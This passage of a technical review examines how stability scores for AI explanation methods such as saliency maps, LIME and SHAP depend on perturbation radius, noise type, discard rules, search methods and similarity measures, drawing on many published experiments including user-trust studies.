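All three combinations were more faithful than any single method, and two were at least about as stable as the most stable single method. There was a trade-off only among the combinations, where switching from weights chosen for stability to weights chosen for faithfulness reduced infidelity by 5 percent but made the stability score 75 percent worse. Apparently, both properties can be improved beyond what ordinary methods achieve before one has to get worse. However, the combinations had an advantage because Decker and colleagues chose their weights using measures much like the ones in the table.

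### Testing the scores themselves

Some researchers have tested whether the scores measure what they should. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) proposed conditions for a sound measure and built a tool, MetaQuantus, to check them. They applied it to ten measures, including max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) report that this led to no clear conclusions about those two measures.

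Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity on two cases where they believed they knew what the scores should be. In the first, they trained a decision tree on artificial images of simple shapes and derived each explanation from the path the tree took to its prediction. They expected perfect stability, which means a score of 0, and both scores were 0.000.

That is weak support for the scores, since a constant explanation would also get 0. A tester also shouldn't always expect 0, because correct explanations sometimes have to change.

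In the second case, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the explanations with random noise and the predictions with random numbers. They expected a score of 1, which would mean a complete lack of stability. Max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average-sensitivity was 0.010, both close to perfect. They concluded that the scores are unreliable.

The result can't support that conclusion, for three reasons. First, neither score has an upper limit, and the distance between two random maps depends on the number of pixels. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so two independent maps with $d$ pixels should be about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, or about 40 for maps of only 28 by 28 pixels.

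Second, the formulas published by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues can't produce a score of 0.011 from fresh noise of that size. Even a map with a single pixel would typically change by more than 1. Their software must have rescaled something or reused the noise. Rescaling seems more likely, since reused noise would give exactly 0. For example, if the software divided each distance by the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel values, and a typical pixel value was about 130 on a scale from 0 to 255, the score would be 1.41/130, or about 0.011.

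Third, their account of the error doesn't match their formulas. They blame a rule that keeps only copies with nearly the same prediction as the original, but the formulas limit the distance between inputs. Such a rule wouldn't explain the result anyway. The explanations were random regardless of the prediction, so the copies it kept would still have had unrelated maps.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether max-sensitivity can detect random explanations. It does show how easily someone could misread the score, since 0.011 looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know what random explanations would score. A tester can avoid this by scoring random explanations with the same software and settings, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their control method. If a real method doesn't clearly beat random explanations, its low score is no evidence that its explanations are right.

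### Felt trust and warranted trust

People can trust an explanation because it is reliable or because it looks convincing. Only trust based on reliability is warranted, but questionnaires mostly measure trust based on how convincing the explanation looks.

Making saliency maps more stable can increase people's trust in them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained image classifiers to resist perturbations and added a layer that smooths the network's internal representations. The resulting saliency maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. Participants in a 65-person study rated these maps as more trustworthy.

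A good score for the maps does not show that the classifier is accurate. On ImageNette, a small collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was right 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent for an ordinarily trained one. Bhusal and colleagues report that the maps remained faithful, so the maps may well be accurate explanations of a worse classifier. Someone who chose between the two classifiers by their maps could end up with about nine times as many errors.

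Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles. The students answered alone, then saw an AI model's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a heat map or a text by a language model. They could revise their answer each time.

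| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved participants' accuracy, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not make them more accurate. With 27 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit. But a second experiment with 100 people also found no significant gain from explanations over the AI's answer alone.

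In a third experiment, by contrast, people's trust was partly warranted. Eighty people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5 percent right, and those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 percent. The explanations helped people accept the AI's correct answers and correct its wrong ones. People corrected 47.5 percent of the wrong answers with explanations and 27.5 percent without them, so even with explanations they failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

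Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But the experiments also used different AI models, so we can't tell whether the type of problem or the model caused the difference.

Other studies from 2026 are similarly divided:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, with no measurable drop in how often they overruled wrong advice. The paper cautions that this does not show that explanations help people tell the two apart.
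- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Participants in all of these studies were not told how stable the explanations were, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether a stability score helps people decide when to trust an explanation. The closest is *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which tested other scores of explanation quality. Participants judged whether an AI's answer to a question about an image was right. They saw the question, the answer and the AI's written explanation, but not the image.

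Some participants also saw a quality score. It was based on the share of the explanation's visual details that a second AI model could confirm and on how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one of the two sets of questions, seeing this score raised the accuracy of participants' judgments by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

People responded to the score's value and paid little attention to its name. When He and colleagues showed the same score under a different label, the results hardly changed. Users' accuracy depended more on how closely the score tracked whether the AI was right, which accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in their accuracy across four kinds of score.

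A stability score would probably work the same way, helping people only where stable explanations tend to accompany correct predictions, which isn't guaranteed. In the bank data that Vascotto and colleagues used, stability tended to be higher when the models disagreed, so a high score might well have led staff to trust the predictions that most needed checking.

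## How far does the verdict depend on the perturbation chosen?

The same explanation of the same input can get a perfect stability score or a poor one, depending on how large a perturbation the tester allows. This effect can be calculated exactly for a simple model that outputs the larger of two numbers, max(*x*₁, *x*₂).

### One input at three radii

At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0). Suppose the tester adds an independent random number between −*r* and *r* to each input. The copies then fill a square with an area of 4*r*². The gradient flips to (0, 1) wherever the second number is the larger, which happens in a triangle at one corner of the square. At the tip of that corner, the second number has risen by *r* and the first has fallen by *r*, so the second leads by 2*r* − 0.01. Each short side of the triangle has this length, and the share of copies that flip is

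$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(2r - 0.01)^2}{4r^2} = \frac{(2r - 0.01)^2}{8r^2} \qquad \text{for } r > 0.005$$

If *r* is 0.005 or less, no copy flips. When *r* is 0.01, the formula gives 0.01² / (8 × 0.01²), or one copy in eight. When *r* is 0.1, it gives 0.19² / 0.08, or about 45 percent. Each flip moves the explanation by 1.41, so average-sensitivity is 1.41 times the share of copies that flip. The last column gives the same score for SmoothGrad with a noise level (σ) of 0.1.

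| Radius | Copies that flip | Max-sensitivity, plain gradient | Average-sensitivity, plain gradient | Average-sensitivity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 12.5% | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Max-sensitivity jumps from 0 to 1.41 once the radius exceeds 0.005 and then stays there, so it is the same at a radius of 0.01 as at 0.1. Average-sensitivity keeps rising as the radius grows.

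Which of the two methods is more stable also depends on the radius. At 0.004, the plain gradient is more stable because it doesn't change at all, while SmoothGrad's average shifts slightly. At the two larger radii, SmoothGrad is clearly more stable. Both results are correct, so a vendor who wanted to advertise plain gradients could truthfully publish the score of 0 from the test at 0.004.

The right radius depends on how much inputs vary in use, which can't be determined from the model alone. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) at least ties the radius to the data by deriving it from how far apart images of different classes lie. The result is 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for photographs of faces. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* uses four limits on the change per pixel (2, 4, 8 and 16) and combines the results into the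 area under a curve. That leaves less room for picking a convenient radius, although a single area can still hide the point at which the ranking of two methods reverses.

### The same radius, a different neighbourhood

The same radius can give different results depending on how the tester measures distance. With a radius of 0.006, a disc around (1.00, 0.99) does not reach the line where the two numbers are equal, which is 0.0071 away. A square with the same radius crosses that line because its corners are 0.0085 from the centre. Max-sensitivity is 0 for the disc and 1.41 for the square.

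The gap widens with the number of features, because the corners of a cube with *d* dimensions are √*d* times as far from the centre as its faces, or 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The formulas often don't specify which measure of distance to use. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of explanations for models that read documents, defines max-sensitivity over all inputs within distance *r*, but then draws noise for each value from the range −*r* to *r*. The two descriptions agree only if "distance" means the largest change to any single value.

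The distribution of the noise matters as well. Uniform noise has a maximum size, but Gaussian noise (the bell curve) doesn't. At a radius of 0.004, uniform noise never flips the gradient in the two-number model. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 0.0023, flips it in about one copy in 900. With enough copies, the tester would record a max-sensitivity of 1.41 instead of 0.

Both of these add an independent random number to each feature. Other kinds of change can give quite different results:

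- *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests models that explain an image by scoring named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. In one set of results, the mildest JPEG compression and the mildest Gaussian noise left the ranking of concepts about equally intact, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. At the third of five severity levels, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.56.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on malaria diagnosis, shows Grad-CAM maps for a blood-smear image. The map held up fairly well under severe blur but changed substantially under severe Gaussian noise and under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.
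- Pawlicki's study of SHAP, as *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reports it, found that shuffling feature values disturbed explanations more than inserting medians or adding Gaussian noise.

"Severity 3" does different amounts of damage depending on the type of change. In the concept study, the classifier was right on 54 percent of the images at the third level of JPEG compression, but on only 36 percent at that level of Gaussian noise. Some of the difference in the explanations probably reflects the classifier's lower accuracy under noise. To compare types of change fairly, a tester could first adjust each one until it changes the model's output by the same amount.

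### What the discard rule leaves behind

Most tests discard copies whose predicted label has changed, and this can remove most of the sample. Kiourti and colleagues give figures for one image:

| Noise per pixel | Standard deviation | Copies misclassified | Left from 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, up to 0.05 | 0.029 | about 50% | about 25 |
| Uniform, up to 0.06 | 0.035 | 85% | 7 or 8 |
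| Gaussian | 0.04 | about 97.5% | 1 |

They also tried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 and report results similar to those from uniform noise. The amount of noise seems to have mattered more than its shape. Over thousands of pixels, random noise of either kind has nearly the same total length every time, so the hard edge that mattered with two features has little effect.

Discarding copies distorts the score. A larger neighbourhood cannot lower the true maximum if no copies are discarded. But when a discard rule applies, a tester who starts from 50 copies may record a lower maximum at a higher noise level because fewer copies are left to reveal a problem, making the method look more stable as the noise increases. If one surviving copy in ten has a badly changed explanation, the chance of seeing at least one such copy is 93 percent with 25 survivors, about 55 percent with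 seven or eight, and 10 percent with one.

The surviving copies are also unrepresentative, because their noise happened not to push the image across the model's decision boundary. A test with a stated radius of 0.06 then covers only the part of the neighbourhood where the model's prediction stayed the same, and its score is weak evidence of robustness in the other 85 percent.

This is a particular problem in comparisons of two models. A model with robust predictions keeps nearly all its copies, while a fragile model loses most of them, so the test has more chances to find an unstable explanation for the robust model. Drawing new copies until each model has the same number of survivors equalizes the counts, but the survivors still come from different regions.

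*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) tests only inputs that the model classified correctly. A bank can't use such a test to find out whether its explanations are stable for applicants whom the model misjudged, who are the people most likely to dispute a refusal.

Huang and colleagues also test perturbations that change the label, which other testers discard. In these cases, an explanation that stays the same is a fault, because it gives the old reasons for a new decision. On 100 digits, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were the most robust methods when the label stayed the same. When the label changed, the methods performed similarly, with layer-wise relevance propagation slightly ahead. Huang and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients does worse when the label changes because it averages over many points, most of which still have the old explanation. This averaging also makes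 it stable when the label stays the same.

### A worst case is only as good as the search

Testers usually report max-sensitivity as the largest change they happened to find. *NoiseGrad* (2021) estimates max-sensitivity from ten random copies. In the two-number model with a radius of 0.01, all ten copies miss the flipped corner 26 percent of the time. About a quarter of testers would therefore report perfect stability, and the rest would report a max-sensitivity of 1.41.

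More random copies help less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues gave random sampling 500,000 copies and gave the same number to a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution. It starts with a varied set of perturbed images, favours those whose explanations have changed most, mixes their pixels to produce new images, alters some at random and repeats. These are the average max-sensitivities over 100 images:

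| Images | Random sampling | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 15.2 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 |
| Faces | 11.3 | 192.2 |

By random sampling, explanations looked most stable for faces. By genetic search, they looked most stable for digits. (The image sizes and radii differ, so neither order says much about the networks, but the reversal comes entirely from the search.)

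Random sampling is likely to miss damaging perturbations when they are rare. Huang and colleagues estimated how often a randomly perturbed copy of an image kept its label but had an explanation whose correlation with the original explanation was below 0.4. For typical images, this was nearly half the copies in CIFAR-10, about one in 200,000 for digits and one in tens of trillions for faces. No practical number of random copies would reveal the problem for faces, though someone testing average-case robustness might reasonably ignore something so rare.

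A better search can still miss the worst case. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, compared two ways of altering short texts to change LIME's explanations of them. Both replace words with others close in meaning, keep the predicted class the same, and stop when the similarity between the old and new explanations falls to a set threshold. The first, a greedy search, takes words in order of their effect on the model and keeps whichever replacement lowers the similarity most. The second, a small genetic algorithm with ten candidate texts and at most ten generations, took about 250 percent more time per text than the greedy search.

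With one similarity measure and a threshold of 30 percent, the greedy search succeeded on 9 percent of medical symptom descriptions and the genetic search on 45 percent. With another measure at the same threshold, the greedy search needed at least seven replacements, while the genetic search needed as few as three. A tester who ran only the greedy search would have thought LIME considerably more stable.

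But the greedy search did better in some of the comparisons. With a third measure and a threshold of 40 percent, it succeeded on 65 percent of the symptom texts, compared with 50 percent for the genetic search. The experiment used only about 20 texts per setting, so small differences mean little. Running both searches and keeping the worse result for each text would be sensible.

A strong search can also succeed by changing the input too much. In one of Burger and Walter's examples, the greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips" in a description of a rash, which met the formal constraints but changed the patient's symptoms. A fair comparison of searches therefore has to check the quality of the altered inputs too. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) does this for its own attack. The attack changed the explanations more than an older one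 did while keeping the sentences closer in meaning to the originals, so the estimated robustness of the same classifiers fell.

A search can prove that an explanation is unstable, but not that it is stable. Proving stability requires a mathematical upper limit on how much the explanation can change, like the one Khan and colleagues proved for SHAP on smooth models. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) extends such limits to a wider family of methods, including LIME, that remove features and observe the effect. The true worst case lies between the largest change a search has found and the upper limit, and the gap may be wide.

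### One pair of explanations, scores from 0.10 to 0.90

Even with the copies fixed, the distance measure can decide the outcome. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give the example of a patient who reports heartburn. Replacing "a lot" with "a lots" and "vomit" with "puked" changed LIME's top four words from "heartburn, eat, vomit, choking" to "heartburn, choking, puked, eat". The similarity between the two explanations was 0.90 by a weighted Jaccard index, 0.72 by the ordinary Jaccard index, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule (which adds up how far each word has moved) and 0.10 by a measure they call Kendall's tau.

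For each combination of measure and threshold, they then searched for damaging word replacements in 50 symptom descriptions. The table gives the share of texts on which the search succeeded. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, giving less weight to each further step.

| Similarity measure | Similarity must fall to 30% | Similarity must fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|
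| Kendall | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman | 18% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 6% | 100% |
| Rank-biased overlap (top-heavy version) | 6% | 24% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0% | 14% |

Anyone could use these results to call LIME either hopelessly unstable or almost perfectly stable. Burger and colleagues consider the Kendall figures useless, because LIME's random variation between runs is enough to produce them. They also propose giving partial credit for synonyms, so that "puked" in place of "vomit" no longer counts as a completely new reason.

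A measure's name also isn't enough to tell readers what it computes. Their formula for the Kendall measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, instead of comparing pairs of features, so one new word near the top can make almost every later position a mismatch.

Scores based on ranks can also make explanations look more stable than they are. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted numerical columns into bins and compared the explanations before and after. Binning changed Kernel SHAP's contributions by up to 59 times as much as they varied between repeated runs. Yet the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979, and the top three features stayed the same. A bank would therefore list the same main reasons for refusing an applicant before and after binning, but the number of points it attributed to each reason would be quite different.

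### Does the order of methods change on real networks?

In the two-number model, changing the radius alone reversed the ranking of plain gradients and SmoothGrad. No published experiment on real networks appears to isolate the radius and report such a reversal, and the closest cases change something else.

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, a method called Square, which measures the effect of removing square patches, was the most stable of eight methods on handwritten digits. Its max-sensitivity was 0.24, against 0.56 for gradients. On ImageNet it was the least stable of those tested, with 1.33 against 1.16. The two tests used different networks as well as different images, so either could explain the reversal.

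Conflicting results from different studies are even harder to interpret. Vascotto and colleagues found LIME more stable than SHAP, while Qureshi and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams used different perturbations, but also different models, versions of SHAP and distance measures, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the perturbations.

A different measure of change is enough to reverse the order of Lin and colleagues' limits for RISE and Banzhaf values, a relative of SHAP that gives every subset of features equal weight. Both methods query the model with many subsets of features and combine the answers. If each answer may change by up to a fixed amount, then with 20 features the limit on the change in the explanation is half as large for RISE as for Banzhaf values. If the Euclidean length of all the changes is capped instead, the limit for Banzhaf values is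 less than half that for RISE. These limits are guarantees about the worst possible model, so actual explanations may not follow either order.

The kind of perturbation can also change which individual explanations look unreliable. Crabbé and van der Schaar scored explanations of heart recordings in two ways, by adding small noise and by applying changes such as time shifts that leave the model's output the same. Perfect agreement between the tests would give a correlation of −1, because a low score is good on one and a high score is good on the other. The actual correlations ranged from −0.62 for integrated gradients to −0.23 for a method that removes features. Using only the noise test to flag doubtful explanations would therefore miss many that the other test would catch. They recommend using both.

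### Is a comparison under one protocol still fair?

Methods can still be compared fairly if they all undergo the same test. If SmoothGrad and plain gradients both explain the same 50 copies, and the tester measures the changes in the same way, the one with the lower score is more stable on those copies. This is the best argument for shared software and benchmarks. A developer who knows which perturbations matter in a particular application can therefore get a useful answer from a single protocol.

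However, the same protocol can suit one method better than another. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, SmoothGrad had an advantage because it smoothed over noise of the same size as the test noise. The same number of copies may also test some methods more thoroughly than others. Fifty copies will probably expose a method that changes a little everywhere, but may miss one that changes drastically in a small corner. A ranking from one radius may also not hold at another. A tester can check this with little extra work, by adding a row to the table in the two-number model, or by repeating the test on a real network at a few radii and with a second type of noise. If the order stays the same, the choice of protocol hardly matters. If it changes, each method is more stable under different conditions.

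*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) writes robustness as a function of the input, the neighbourhood, the explanation method and the model. A score that comes without its neighbourhood is therefore incomplete. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, build the choice into their definition:

$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big[d\big(\phi(x), \phi(\tau_\omega(x))\big)\big]$$

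Here $\tau_\omega$ is a random change, $\Omega$ is the distribution it comes from, and $d$ is the distance between explanations. ERI stands for Explanation Reliability Index, and 1 is the best score. Sengupta and colleagues calculate separate scores for small noise, duplicated features, retrained models, shifts in the data and changes over time. Stating $\Omega$ makes the score reproducible, but the score still depends on which $\Omega$ is chosen. For example, the index for the plain gradient in the two-number model is 1.00, 0.85 or 0.61 at the three radii in the first table.

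For another team to reproduce a stability score, the report has to state:

- the type of noise, the radius, how it measures distance, the scale of the features and which of them it leaves unchanged;
- how the tester chose the original inputs, and whether they include inputs that the model got wrong;
- the rule for discarding copies, with the number drawn and the number kept for each model;
- whether the copies came from random sampling or a search, and for a search, the algorithm and its budget for each method;
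- the formula for the distance between explanations, including any rescaling, threshold or number of top features;
- the version and settings of the explanation method, including the random seed, since *SAM* found that a new seed alone can change an explanation.

The result would also be easier to interpret alongside reference scores for random explanations and for repeated runs on the unchanged input. A bank could then say, for example, that the two main reasons stayed the same for 96 of 100 copies of an application with incomes up to 50 euros higher or lower. It could add that it discarded 3 further copies because the decision changed, and that repeated runs on the unchanged application agreed 99 times out of 100.

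## Do test perturbations resemble the variation a model meets in use?

Most robustness tests perturb an input by adding a separate random number to each feature, but real inputs rarely vary that way. Two photographs of the same dog differ because the camera moved, the light changed or the phone compressed the file, and each of these alters many pixels together. A stability score measured with random noise helps people who rely on the explanations only if everyday changes affect the explanations in much the same way as the noise does.

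### Pixels, columns and categories

Suppose a photograph shows black railings against a white wall, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the camera moves by the width of one pixel, pixels along the edges of the railings change from black to white or white to black, a change of 1. A test that limits the change to 0.1 per pixel excludes the new photograph, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 stays within the limit, but a test that changes each pixel independently at random has practically no chance of producing that change, because every pixel would have to get brighter at once.

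Adding independent noise to each column of a table weakens the correlations between columns. Suppose age and years of work experience have a correlation of 0.95, and each column has a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. The gap between the two has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each column raises this to about 0.53. If the values follow bell curves, 0.3 percent of real people have a gap that differs from the average by more than three times 0.32, compared with 7 percent of the noisy copies. Some of those copies describe impossible people, such as a 30-year-old with 25 years of work experience.

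Categories have no nearby values. Software often stores a category with four options as four columns, for example (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding noise might give (0.02, −0.01, 0.97, 0.03), which matches none of the four options. The tester could switch to another category instead, but moving a defendant's charge from a misdemeanour to a felony is a large change, and a good explanation might have to change with it.

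Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoided invented inputs by comparing real defendants with one another when they explained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. If two similar defendants get very different explanations, nobody can attribute the difference to invented inputs.

The radius limits what this test can find, however. If the software codes categories as 0 or 1, two people who differ in any category are at least 1 apart. A radius of 0.1, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, would allow comparisons only between people who match in every category. A larger radius would include people who differ in a category, but they would often differ in several other ways too.

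### Why unrealistic inputs can mislead

Training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like those in the training data. Elsewhere, the model can do almost anything without losing accuracy. Suppose a bank has two records of each applicant's monthly salary in thousands of euros, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and they always agree. Its model computes

$$F(x) = x_1 + 0.05\,\big[1 - \cos\big(100(x_1 - x_2)\big)\big]$$

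The part in square brackets is zero for every real applicant, so the output is the salary and the gradient is (1, 0). If noise pushes the two columns 16 euros apart, the gradient becomes about (6, −5). A test with independent noise would therefore rate the gradient as very unstable. If the tester changed both columns together, as a real pay rise would, the gradient would stay the same.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, criticize earlier tests of saliency maps because, in every example they examined, the perturbed images lay outside the training distribution. They find it hard to justify any claim about whether explanations of such images should change. Their own test uses only kinds of change that the networks were also trained on.

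But unrealistic inputs can still affect the explanations of real ones, because many explanation methods run the model on altered inputs. LIME blanks out patches of a photograph, and integrated gradients with a black baseline uses a series of darkened copies. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, an earlier paper by Vascotto's group, cites work showing that, for any classifier, someone can build another that behaves the same on familiar data but produces biased explanations. A test restricted to realistic changes could give those explanations a high stability score.

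### When the image moves, the explanation should move too

Changing a photograph's brightness doesn't move the dog in it, so the saliency map should stay the same. If the photograph is shifted or rotated, the highlighted area should move with the dog. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply this rule to models whose output stays exactly the same under the change. An ordinary image classifier's output may change when the photograph is rotated by 15 degrees. Before comparing the two maps, the tester has to realign them by reversing the movement on the new map or applying it to the old one.

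Skipping this step can make a perfect explanation look bad. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by about 13 pixels. If the most important pixels form a small cluster there, the old and new clusters may not overlap.

Realignment introduces small errors. Rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so a map rotated forwards and then back is slightly blurred. The tester can measure this blur by rotating the original map forwards and back, without running the model again. Shifting or rotating an image also moves part of the scene out of the frame and leaves a gap that the software has to fill. A 20-pixel shift leaves an empty strip covering 9 percent of a 224-by-224 image. The tester can exclude the strip when comparing maps, but it is still part of the network's input.

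### Five everyday changes on 70,000 images

The largest recent test of this kind is by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*. They applied five changes, each at one fixed strength, to about 70,000 images:

- a rotation by 15 degrees, as from a handheld camera;
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels, to imitate imprecise cropping around an object;
- an increase in brightness by half;
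- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, to imitate a sensor in low light;
- JPEG compression at quality 40, to imitate a slow connection.

They explained four networks with four methods and kept only pairs of images with the same predicted class. For each pair of maps, they averaged three scores: structural similarity, rank correlation and the Jaccard overlap of the 100 highest values. These are the results for ImageNet, where 1 is best:

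| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order of the methods was the same on the two other image collections, CIFAR-10 and COCO (photographs of everyday scenes).

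Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled their rank correlations from the usual range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, so 0.5 means that the two rankings are unrelated. LIME's 0.582 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.16, which is close to chance, although they describe its ranking as comparatively well preserved.

The average score across the three methods other than LIME was 0.497 for the geometric changes, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for JPEG compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that noise-only benchmarks overestimate how robust explanations are.

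That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They don't describe realigning the maps, and their formulas compare the maps of the original and rotated images directly. The lower score for geometric changes is therefore probably due in part to explanations that moved correctly with the image.

The missing realignment also favours Grad-CAM. In the convolutional networks, its maps start as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide after enlargement. An object that moves 13 or 20 pixels shifts by less than one cell, so its Grad-CAM map can stay much the same.

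The filter for unchanged predictions kept, on average, 34.5 percent of pairs for noise and 30.9 percent for rotation, but only 1.0 percent for JPEG compression, 0.8 percent for brightness and 0.1 percent for shifts. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that the comparison between geometric and other changes is therefore mainly between rotation and noise.

Some of the reported counts also contradict one another. The share of pairs kept after a shift never exceeded 0.6 percent, which is at most 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images. Yet the paper also reports that at least 553 pairs were kept in every condition.

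The networks were also poorly matched to two of the three datasets. For CIFAR-10, the networks kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the final layer without further training, so its weights were presumably random. ImageNet is therefore the most informative of the three.

### What remains after realignment

Geometric changes disrupt explanation maps more than colour changes do, even after the tester realigns the maps. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested eight explanation methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using only those that the network classified correctly. For each geometric change, they moved the original image's map in the same way, ignored parts of the scene missing from either image, and measured the correlation between the moved map and the changed image's map.

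They also made the different kinds of change comparable by choosing, for each kind, a range of strengths that at one end lowered the network's average confidence by at least 10 percent. They then divided a stability score for the explanations by a similar score for the prediction. A result below 1 means the explanations were less stable than the prediction. The table shows five of the eight methods on a ResNet50 network.

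| Method | Brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Deconvolution | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, most stable version | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Plain gradients | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Deconvolution passes signals from the network's output back to the pixels, keeping only positive values on the way. It was the second most stable of the eight methods under changes in brightness but only fifth under rotation, so someone who had tested only brightness would have overrated its stability.

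Guided backpropagation came first in both columns, but it did poorly on a test of faithfulness that blacks out the most important pixels. Tětková and Hansen cite earlier work showing that this method and deconvolution partly reconstruct the image and depend little on the model. The versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did well on both stability and faithfulness.

Tětková and Hansen compared networks trained with many changes to the images, such as rotation and recolouring, with networks trained with few. They found almost no difference in how stable the explanations were under changes in brightness.

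Daroya and colleagues also realigned their maps. They combined two scores:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Consistency is the average similarity of the maps when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity is their average difference when the prediction changes, because the image has changed or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. In a test that changed only brightness or colour, a method that always returned the same map would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE would be 0.

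Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 65 percent of the combinations of network and dataset, which supports its first place in the 2026 test. But its lead was small, with an overall average of 64.7 percent against 63.2 percent for BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. For a ResNet50 network that identifies bird species, Grad-CAM scored 44 percent and integrated gradients 60 percent. Daroya and colleagues think Grad-CAM may hide the small differences that distinguish similar birds because it highlights large areas.

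A poor score after realignment can still come from the model. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, point out that when an image is flipped or rotated, a network may switch from relying on the object to relying on another part of the scene, even if it predicts the same class. A faithful map should show that switch. They retrained a ViT-B/16 network to rely on corresponding parts of the original and transformed images. The stability of its explanations rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and its accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage points. Some improvement was to be expected because the training directly rewarded matching explanations, but the gain suggests that part of the instability came from the network.

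### Medical images under corruption and attack

The best explanation method for a hospital can depend on whether it is worried about poor image quality or deliberate manipulation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested for both problems with eight networks and ten explanation methods, using chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions.

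For natural corruption, they reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise, a grainy disturbance from sensors or electronics. For the attack, they searched for a change that made the most important pixels in the original map look unimportant without changing the predicted class. They limited the change to 2/255 per pixel. The search took up to 100 steps per image, so they attacked only 100 images for each method.

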